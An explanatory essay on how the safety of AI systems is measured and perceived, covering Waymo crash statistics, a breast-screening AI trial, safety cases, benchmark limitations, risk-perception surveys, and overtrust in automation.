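There is very strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on these streets when safety is measured by injuries. Waymo had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, while human drivers would have been expected to have 93. These figures show no sign of the pattern that Koopman and Widen worried about, in which total harm falls but harm to pedestrians rises.

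Deaths are another matter. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison, and it publishes no separate count. There has been at least one fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another of them. The table's first row includes deaths, so the number of fatal crashes in it is between one and three. One would give an upper bound of 1.7 per 100 million miles and three would give 2.9. Both are above the national rate of 1.10 deaths, so the record can't yet show that the cars kill fewer people, although nothing in it suggests that they kill more. (Waymo leaves out possible serious crashes until it obtains the police report, so the count could rise.)

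A record without crashes can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in their first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, which its website reports as a 100% reduction. But by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on their rate of such crashes is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. Human drivers would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash. At an earlier count of 5.4 million miles, Waymo estimated that human drivers would have had only about 1.2 of these crashes.

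### Disputes over the comparison

The average driver may be too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) reported the IIHS results under a headline that called the human safety bar "way too low", and Britain's draft principles require the standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims provide a partial answer. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

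The choice of benchmark matters more when the gap between the system and the average driver is small. A stricter benchmark could reverse the imaginary fleet's small lead over the average driver. But careful drivers would match Waymo on injuries only if their injury-crash rate were below a fifth of the average, which seems unlikely.

The human figures also leave out many crashes. IIHS estimates that drivers fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, whereas robotaxi companies must report even minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate, using an estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, its 82% reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the human rates for crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so it probably understates its advantage there.

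For minor crashes, the answer depends much more on judgement. IIHS researchers read the companies' reports and decided that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the crashes to the police. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a written version of the same test and got 27%. If that difference applied equally to Waymo's crashes, the 68% reduction would shrink to about 60%.

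Jang also found that the car was empty in about half of driverless crashes, so it had no occupants who could be injured. Across all operators, 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. The share was 44% when the driverless car was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo responds that its figures include injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as injury crashes, so empty cars can't account for most of the reduction.

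Lorenzo Strigini, a researcher on software reliability, pointed out in a mailing-list discussion that RAND's calculation requires the system and its use to stay the same (Strigini, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). Waymo, however, repeatedly changes its software and pools the miles driven by every version. It argues that recent versions account for most of the miles and that separating the miles by version would leave too few for each.

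If only the latest 50 million miles counted, human drivers would be expected to have about 190 injury crashes over that distance, so a large improvement would still be obvious. But they would be expected to cause only about 0.5 deaths, and even a record of no deaths would leave an upper bound of 6 deaths per 100 million miles. Restarting the count at each update would therefore weaken the claim about injuries only slightly, but it would rule out any claim about deaths for years.

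Waymo's totals include every crash regardless of fault, which it considers a legal question. Jang's figures give some idea of who hits whom. Rear-end crashes between two human drivers involve one striking vehicle for each struck vehicle, a ratio of 1. For driverless cars in the more severe rear-end crashes, the ratio was 0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). This suggests that driverless cars seldom run into the car ahead, but braking abruptly could also lower the ratio by causing them to be hit more often. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the cars were moving at impact.

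The companies' own crash descriptions are a poor guide to fault. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. The language model, given the companies' descriptions, classified it that way in only 7 of them.

American rules do not require driverless car companies to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates for other companies. A company with worse figures would have less reason to publish its mileage, so it would be a mistake to treat Waymo's record as typical of driverless cars.

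### A trial in breast screening

Medical researchers can avoid some of these disputes by assigning patients at random. In the MASAI trial, Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues divided about 106,000 Swedish women attending breast screening into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal. In the other, a commercial model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

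The main endpoint was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Radiologists overlooked some of these cancers, so the endpoint depends on what later happened to the women, not just on whether a model agrees with a radiologist's label.

*The Lancet* published the result in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). This was a non-inferiority trial, meaning the researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher than usual. The top of the interval, 1.18, was just below the limit of 1.20, so the model passed. Because the interval includes 1, the trial does not show that the model reduced interval cancers.

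Screening with the model detected a larger share of cancers (80.5%, against 73.8%) at the same rate of false alarms, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. These results are good evidence for the whole procedure, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram. They do not show that the model would be safe on its own, or that another model would do as well. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which would take many more years of follow-up.

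### Why test scores are not risks

Before anyone uses a model, its developers usually have only a test score. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), engineers from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway SNCF examined why this is awkward for certification. They described three sources of error in a learned model.

The best rule that a type of model can express may still differ from the correct one (approximation error). The training set is only a sample, so the rule that fits it best may not be the best rule for everyone (estimation error). Training may also stop before it finds the rule that best fits the sample (optimisation error). A test score measures the combined effect of all three errors, but only on cases like those in the test. The engineers therefore listed statistical assessment as one of seven challenges, along with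 others such as specifying what the component should do and checking that the data represent its intended use.

Even on a perfectly representative test set, a model's score can't measure what happens after an error. The chest-scan model misses 8 of the hospital's 4,000 urgent cases a year. Suppose that without any safeguard, all 8 patients are harmed. A worse model might miss 16, but if a radiologist read every scan within four hours and this protected seven in eight of those patients, only 2 would be harmed. The less accurate model would then be safer in use.

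Similar problems affect AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, mostly for chatbots and other general models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks that their designers knew about and had defined in advance. Just 5 dealt with well-documented problems that safety tests usually ignore, such as distribution shift. A high score on most benchmarks is therefore no evidence that a model will avoid a failure like the one the new scanner caused.

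In 79% of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or fail rate. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Risk combines probability with severity, and most of these benchmarks leave out severity.

The probability half is also missing, because a failure rate on test questions is not a failure rate in use. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for benchmarks that measure how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests:

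$\text{frequency of unsafe answers} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of such requests in real use}$

An older chatbot, Claude 3 Haiku, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. In a collection of real conversations, about 5 in 10,000 requests concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. The formula gives roughly one unsafe answer in 91,000 requests for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference that the two refusal rates hardly suggest. (The paper's figures for violence and sexual content do not follow from its own formula. With the same inputs, they should be about 1.5 and 9 in 1,000.)

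The correction improves the estimate of how often people see unsafe answers, but it doesn't measure risk, because some unsafe answers do much more harm than others. One answer that encourages a suicide could be worse than a great many insults. The formula also assumes that a refusal doesn't change what people ask next, but a determined person will rephrase a refused request. If each attempt had an independent 2.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 67%.

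### Safety cases

To write a safety case, engineers start with one overall claim, that the system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. They divide it into smaller claims until they can support each with a test, an analysis or data from use. If the hospital wanted to argue that the chest-scan model does no unacceptable harm to its patients, part of the safety case might look like this:

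| Claim | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| The model misses at most 5 urgent cases in 1,000 | A test with 2 misses in 1,260 cases |
| The test patients resemble the hospital's patients | A comparison of ages, illnesses and scanners |
| No patient waits long after a miss | Records showing that radiologists read every scan within four hours |
| Staff will notice if the model gets worse | A monthly count of misses |

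When the hospital bought its new scanner, anyone checking this table would have seen that the second claim had lost its support.

Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is ready, and later checks that decision against its crash statistics. It says that having fewer crashes than human drivers does not settle whether its cars are safe enough. Strigini thinks Kalra and Paddock were right about developers whose only evidence is mileage, but a safety case can draw on other kinds. For example, Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about deaths, but they only cover crashes that humans get into, so they can't reveal a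 mistake that no human driver would make.

Nancy Leveson's main objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may not look hard for evidence that it isn't. Holloway and Johnson had raised a related concern in 2009 in *Towards a Comprehensive Consideration of Epistemic Questions in Software System Safety*, asking how to stop safety evaluations from becoming mere attempts to convince a regulator. They also asked whether a long period without accidents is enough to demonstrate safety.

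The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the standard example of both problems. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe after some thirty years of service.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from having developers assess their own products, which almost any approval system does. They add that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. This is fair, but it helps only if someone challenges them. The Nimrod's safety case went ahead even though it had an independent adviser.

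Leveson would instead have engineers start by searching for ways the system could cause harm. Safety cases can include that search. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby recommend that writers of safety cases look for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. The hospital could ask a radiologist who had no part in choosing the model to collect scans that it gets wrong, and could refuse to approve the safety case until that radiologist had tested the model on images from every scanner the hospital was considering buying.

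## Subjective safety and its gap from actual safety

Even if the hospital collected all of this evidence, patients might still fear the chest-scan model, or doctors might trust it too much. Subjective safety depends on what these people believe or feel, which can change while the model's miss rate stays the same.

### Whose perception counts

A claim that people think a model is safe needs to specify which people, because the effects of the belief depend on who holds it. A passenger who thinks a driverless car is dangerous can take the bus, but a pedestrian who thinks so still has to cross the road in front of it. A regulator who thinks so may never allow it on the road. A radiologist who believes that a chest-scan model catches everything may read the unflagged scans less carefully, which raises the actual risk.

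Many patients have no belief about the model because nobody told them that software ordered the queue. For them, the model is neither subjectively safe nor subjectively unsafe, so a lack of complaints does not show that a hospital's patients feel safe.

The "entity" in the definition by Vonderhaar and colleagues could in principle be the model itself, but a model's confidence score is not a perception of safety. Many models output such a score with each answer, such as 97% for "not urgent". It estimates how likely the label is to be right, not how harmful an error would be. Two scans could both score 97% even if an error would mean missing a mild infection in one and a torn artery in the other. The score also doesn't reflect the hospital's limit of 5 misses in 1,000. A doctor may still form a perception of safety after reading it.

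A developer could train a second model to estimate the chance that a patient will be harmed. That model would at least estimate the right quantity, but "risk estimate" is a clearer name for its output than "perception".

### Trust as willingness to be vulnerable

Vonderhaar and colleagues link subjective safety to trust. In their view, people trust a model if they accept its decisions and act on them despite the uncertainty. People must be "willing to be vulnerable to its decisions" in the belief that no harm will come to them.

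Subjective safety combines a belief with a willingness to act, and people can have one without the other. Patients at the remote clinic may think its model is risky and still accept it to avoid a week's wait. A driver may believe that an automated car is safer and still prefer to drive.

The account also fits a passenger better than a radiologist, because the passenger both decides to rely on the car and gets hurt if it crashes. The radiologist decides to rely on the model, but the patient is vulnerable to its mistakes.

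### How researchers measure it

Researchers have several ways to measure perceived safety:

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questionnaire after using a system | How people say they felt, or what they thought of it | Feelings they did not notice or would rather not admit |
| Bodily signs, such as heart rate and sweating | Arousal from moment to moment, without interrupting | Its cause, since excitement and fear can look alike |
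| Behaviour, such as where a driver looks | Whether people rely on the system | Their reasons for relying on it |
| Opinion survey | The views of many people, including those who have never used the system | What they would do when faced with it |

Robotics researchers often use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Its measure of perceived safety has people rate their own state on scales such as anxious to relaxed and agitated to calm. These scales don't measure whether the robot could hurt anyone, so someone who hasn't noticed its heavy metal arm can score as feeling perfectly safe.

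Dana Kulić and Elizabeth Croft recorded people's heart rate, sweating and frown-muscle activity while a robot arm moved near them. These signals can show when a person became tense, but researchers still need to ask the person what caused it.

People's stated opinion of a system can also differ from how they act on its advice. Susanne Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave 265 doctors chest X-rays together with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, yet wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whichever label it carried. Someone who saw only the ratings would have thought the radiologists were being cautious about the AI's advice when making diagnoses.

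### What makes a risk feel large

People do not judge risks by expected harm alone. In a classic study, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked people to judge 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They rated each item on nine characteristics. Two of these concern knowledge, so Möller counts eight, which apply quite differently to the two examples in this article:

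| Characteristic of the risk | Passenger in a driverless car | Patient whose scan a model sorts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary or not | Voluntary | Usually not |
| Immediate or delayed | Immediate | Often delayed |
| Known or unknown | Better known for injuries than for deaths | Unknown to most patients |
| Controllable or not | Hardly | No |
| New or old | New | New |
| Kills one at a time or many at once | Usually one, but a faulty update could affect many cars | One at a time |
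| Familiar or dreaded | Dreaded by many | Hardly considered |
| Fatal or not when things go wrong | Sometimes | Sometimes |

The answers mostly reduced to two factors. One was dread, which was high for risks that seemed catastrophic, fatal and frightening. The other was how unknown a risk seemed. Risks scored high on this factor if they were new, poorly understood and delayed in their effects.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of perceived risks had hardly changed in almost 40 years. On a scale where the least risky item was rated 10, nuclear power averaged 64 and motor vehicles 50, although cars kill and injure far more people. Participants wanted motor vehicles to be about five to eight times safer before they would call the risk acceptable.

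*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025), a newer replication with 382 participants, added concerns such as fake news. The two factors again fitted the average answers, but they fitted individuals' answers only modestly. They are therefore a better guide to what a population will fear than to what a particular patient will fear.

The study also found that people who saw more benefit in something saw much less risk in it. Actual benefits and risks do not have to be related this way, since a powerful drug can have large benefits and serious side effects. A common explanation, known as the affect heuristic, is that people judge both benefit and risk by whether they like the thing. If so, a pleasant ride could make a car seem safer without providing evidence about its crash risk.

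Human control can also make people feel safer without making them safer. Möller compares a nuclear plant that runs almost automatically with one that depends on frequent decisions by its staff. Many people would feel safer with humans in charge, but if the staff are badly trained, the automatic plant is safer. Even excellent staff cannot make some adjustments as fast as a machine. Möller concludes that control affects safety only by changing the probability or severity of harm, and that it can increase or decrease either one.

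News also affects how safe people feel. The American Automobile Association (AAA) found that 63% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car in late 2017 and 73% in April 2018. Between the two surveys, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. One death among some 37,000 on American roads that year is little evidence about the average risk, but it was a reasonable ground for distrusting Uber's testing.

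### How much safer than human drivers

Several experiments have tried to measure how safe people want automated cars to be. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) then repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea.

Each participant read about either human-driven or self-driving vehicles and rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. The options were "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two as acceptance and plotted the share of participants who accepted each risk, so they could read off the risk that, say, half would accept.

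In Korea, half of respondents accepted a yearly risk of death of 10 in a million from human-driven vehicles, but only 2.2 in a million from self-driving ones. On average across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, self-driving vehicles had to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China) and property damage (3.5 in both countries).

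Under these standards, half the Koreans would accept the human drivers, but fewer than half would accept the imaginary driverless fleet, even though it is safer. Its risk is 4 in a million, compared with 5.5 in a million for human drivers on the same trips.

But each person in the survey saw only one kind of vehicle, so nobody compared the two directly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people may also find it hard to tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million. And Korea's actual death rate was over eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers, yet people kept using the roads. The ratio between the answers for the two kinds of vehicle is therefore probably more informative than either answer alone.

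Liu and colleagues next asked why people accept less risk from a machine. They told 292 Chinese students to imagine taking a taxi. Half read that a human would drive it and half that it would drive itself, and both groups read that the driver or car had the average safety record of human drivers. On a ten-point scale, trust averaged 6.4 for the driver and 5.4 for the car, while fear averaged 4.0 for the driver and 6.3 for the car. The difference in trust statistically accounted for the lower acceptance of risk, but the difference in fear did not. But in a similar experiment with 273 Korean students, fear accounted for more of their reluctance to get into the car than lower trust did.

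Another 120 Koreans read about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as human drivers. They accepted its risk as readily as the first group accepted the human-driven taxi's, and trusted it about as much, but they were more afraid of it (5.4 against 3.5). So a fivefold improvement in safety may make a risk acceptable to people without removing their fear.

Americans also demand a high level of safety. In another paper called *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 1,745 Americans how safe a self-driving car or a human ride-share driver would have to be before they would ride with one. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that had 10% fewer accidents than average drivers.

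People who considered themselves safer drivers demanded more. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. (This is less absurd than it sounds. If one driver in ten causes all the crashes, the other nine really are much safer than the average.)

The researchers therefore asked another 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, whereas an accurate median would be 50%. Most of this group also demanded more from a self-driving car than from a human driver.

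A third experiment, with 1,925 people, tested whether correcting this overconfidence would lower people's safety demands. Half of them were told that most people overrate themselves. They lowered their own average rank from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not fall by a statistically significant amount. Overconfidence may therefore be correlated with high demands without being a major cause of them.

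All these answers are about imaginary rides, and Shariff and colleagues warn that people could behave differently on real ones. The standard from the Asian surveys, four to five times as safe as human drivers, means 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so by this rough comparison they already meet that standard on injuries.

### What the public thought in 2025 and 2026

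*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents, conducted between February and May. Although Waymo operates in Los Angeles, only 5% had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that such taxis were safe. Some of the doubters may not know the crash figures, and others may not believe them.

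AAA's January 2025 survey of more than 1,000 drivers found that 61% were afraid to ride in a self-driving car, down from 66% a year earlier (FI Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025). The share who would trust one rose from 9% to 13% (Puma, *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*). But from 2019 to 2025, comfort with robotaxis declined, while comfort with fully automated trains increased (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, 2026). Malfunction was the most common worry.

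Public opinion of robotaxis may be shifting again. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) described Americans in October as warming to them. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026 the public's impression of Waymo worsened while more people considered using it. This is another sign that people's feelings about a system and their willingness to use it can change separately. *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) reported that Texans support self-driving vehicles and also want stronger safety standards for them.

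In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. This unease does not necessarily reflect a belief that the cars will crash. Jervis (2026), in *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, reports that Britons fear job losses most. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners felt uncomfortable but tended to believe that such cars would one day be as safe as human-driven ones.

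Two large surveys on medical AI published in 2025 used answers collected in 2023. Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt found that 58% of American adults had little trust in their health system to make sure an AI tool would not harm them. Felix Busch and colleagues surveyed almost 14,000 hospital patients in 43 countries and found that 58% viewed AI in healthcare positively, while about 73% wanted doctors to lead decisions even if that made the results slightly less accurate.

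The two 58% figures do not conflict, because the American question was about the health system and the international one was about AI. A patient can think well of the technology and still doubt that the hospital will notice when a new scanner makes the AI perform worse.

### Overtrust

Overtrust means relying on a system more than its actual safety justifies. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) demonstrated it with 27 radiologists, who rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

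| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating for fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Every mammogram had a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have done without one. A commercial product would probably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but doctors would then have even less reason to stay alert.

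A fatal crash in California in March 2018 illustrates overtrust. A Tesla using the Autopilot driver-assistance system steered out of its lane on a motorway and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash and that a phone game had probably distracted the driver. It cited the system's limitations and the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot.

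The driver had told family members that the car steered towards that same barrier, and so probably did not simply believe that the system was safe. People can know about a danger and still act as if it were absent, especially after many uneventful trips.

In 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the warnings were enough.

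Names may contribute to such expectations. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports an AAA survey in which 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot or ProPILOT to drive without supervision. The survey also found growing fear of fully self-driving cars, so the public can overtrust one kind of automation while distrusting another.

Improving a system can also make its users less attentive. Suppose an assistance system makes a dangerous mistake on 1 trip in 10, and its nervous driver catches 99% of these mistakes, so 1 trip in 1,000 ends badly. The maker then reduces the mistakes to 1 trip in 1,000, but the driver pays less attention and catches only half of them, so 1 trip in 2,000 ends badly. The car and driver together are only twice as safe as before, although the system makes dangerous mistakes 100 times less often.

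### Distrust

Distrust also causes deaths, but its victims are harder to identify. If half the passengers of the imaginary fleet drove themselves instead, yearly deaths would rise from 8 to about 9.5. Nobody could tell which of those deaths a driverless car would have prevented, whereas the names of people killed by the fleet would be publicly known.

A 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they were 10% safer than average drivers, instead of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, could save hundreds of thousands of American lives over 30 years. The estimate assumes that early use would help developers improve the cars faster. Shariff and colleagues object that saving those lives also depends on people using the cars, and hardly anyone in their survey wanted one that was only 10% safer.

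Refusing to use a medical model that works can likewise lead to deaths, but the reasons for refusing are sometimes reasonable. Chiara Longoni and colleagues found that people resist medical AI partly because they think it will overlook what is unusual about them. This worry is largely justified for a patient with a rare condition, since the training data may contain no examples of it, but less so for a patient with a common one.

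### Whether explanations and confidence scores help

Trust is well calibrated if people rely on a model when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Developers often hope to calibrate trust by showing an explanation, such as a heat map of the parts of a scan that influenced the model's answer. Vonderhaar and colleagues point out that such methods describe a single decision and do not guarantee that the model is safe.

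Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested model explanations on 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed patients with breathing failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without a model. A fairly good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when heat maps were added as explanations.

The researchers also built models with deliberate faults, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps for the faulty models highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have warned the clinicians, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points. The 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance. (The figures do not subtract exactly because of rounding.)

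Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found something worse in tasks such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. An invented example illustrates why this can look like success. Imagine a doctor who must choose between "urgent" and "not urgent":

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
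| Accepts the model's right answers | 60% | 80% |
| Accepts its wrong answers | 30% | 50% |
| Doctor's accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | 62% | 74% |
| Doctor's accuracy if the model is right 40% of the time | 66% | 62% |

The explanation has made the doctor trust the model more without making the doctor any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The added trust helps when the model is accurate and does harm when it is often wrong. A hospital that tested the explanation only on its old scanner would see accuracy rise by 12 points and might well conclude that doctors now understood the model.

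Confidence scores have done somewhat better. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) had people predict, with a model's help, whether someone's income was above a certain level. People who could see the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. But their final accuracy did not improve, partly because the cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for them too. A radiologist who knows things the model doesn't might gain more from seeing its confidence.

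The score must also be accurate. If the model wrongly labels images from the new scanner "not urgent" with 97% confidence, showing doctors that number makes matters worse. The hospital could instead tell doctors that nobody has tested the model on that scanner. This would not help them decide about any one scan, but it would give them a good reason to stop relying on the model.

### Whether perceived safety should count

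Many risk analysts treat the gap between perceived and actual safety as an error that experts should correct, and some of it clearly is. Surveys have found that many people think of exposure to chemicals as all or nothing, even though the harm depends largely on the dose. A regulator who banned traces of a chemical for this reason would waste money that could have saved lives elsewhere. Möller agrees that such beliefs are false but does not agree that they are irrational, since people can reason well from mistaken information.

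Errors in people's sense of safety are hard to correct. Shariff and colleagues suspect that promises of safety can backfire, because people react especially badly when something that should protect them hurts them. They describe an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff on this "betrayal aversion", in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm.

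If the two kinds of failure are equally bad, these people chose nearly twice the risk. But some of them may think being harmed by a vaccine is worse than being left unprotected. In that case they made no arithmetic mistake, and a leaflet about probabilities would not change their minds.

Another view is that public perceptions of risk are evidence about values that experts leave out. People care whether a risk is voluntary, who bears it and who benefits. Möller argues that voluntariness affects whether a risk is acceptable, not how large it is, so it does not belong in the estimate of risk. Regulators would still have to consider it when deciding what to allow.

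One way to separate objections based on factual errors from those based on values is to ask whether people would still object after learning the facts. A pedestrian who thinks that Waymo's cars injure more people than human drivers do is mistaken, while one who objects to being part of a company's experiment without being asked may already know the injury figures. Researchers cannot distinguish these objections with a survey that asks only whether people feel comfortable.

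People can also reasonably doubt experts about the facts, as the passenger did in allowing for a serious mistake in the carmaker's analysis. Hansson notes that studies of risk perception often contrast people's "subjective risk" with an "objective risk" that is an expert's calculation of expected harm. When the public and the experts disagree widely, something has gone wrong in how society divides the work of acquiring knowledge, but Hansson does not think it follows that the public is at fault.

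Möller (2009), in *Should we follow the experts' advice?*, grants the reply that experts still know more than anyone else, but argues that the vital question is whether their knowledge is good enough, which even the best available knowledge may not be.

Suppose the hospital's data scientist has checked the model on 20 urgent cases from the new scanner and found no misses. Nobody knows more about how the model performs there. But that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%, and the hospital's limit is 0.5%. If the data scientist advised the hospital to use the model, a patient could reasonably refuse without claiming to know more about it.

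How good the evidence for a model's safety must be depends on the stakes, so it is a value judgement, like the choice of a burden of proof. Refusing a model for lack of good evidence means relying on an alternative, perhaps a tired radiologist whose miss rate nobody has measured, and the evidence for that alternative may be no better. The argument for refusal is therefore strongest where the alternative has a long and well-documented record, as human driving does.

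People who want regulators to respect public values disagree about how to discover them. One method is to ask people, as Liu and colleagues did. Another is to infer their values from the risks they already take, which implies that a society that tolerates human drivers should tolerate a machine with the same risk and similar benefits. The two methods give conflicting results, because people say that driving should be several times safer but still drive to work. Someone without a good bus service may have little choice, so their driving is weak evidence that they find the risk acceptable.

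Liu and colleagues propose a compromise modelled on the British bands of risk. Self-driving vehicles no safer than human drivers would be unacceptable, those four to five times as safe might be just tolerable, and the public would broadly accept those dozens to hundreds of times as safe. They do not recommend using it in regulation yet, because delaying the vehicles until they are four times as safe could lead to more deaths.

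Feeling safe may also be valuable in itself. *Most people should probably feel safe most of the time*, a forum post, compares a person to a military unit, which cannot stay on high alert without exhausting its soldiers and neglecting other work. An anxious passenger suffers on every trip, even if the car never crashes. Fearnley and colleagues want AI safety assessments to include psychological harm, so in their view severe fear of a system could count against its actual safety. Even under Fearnley and Habli's narrower definition of harm, a designer could still have other reasons to reduce such distress.

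If feeling safe were all that mattered, however, a company could fit its cars with a stop button that did nothing. The button would reassure passengers but could not help them in an emergency. A working button would not deceive passengers, but it could have the same problem as Möller's plant. Suppose it saved one life a year, but frightened passengers who pressed it on motorways caused two deaths a year in the cars behind. The button would reassure passengers while putting most of the added risk on other people.
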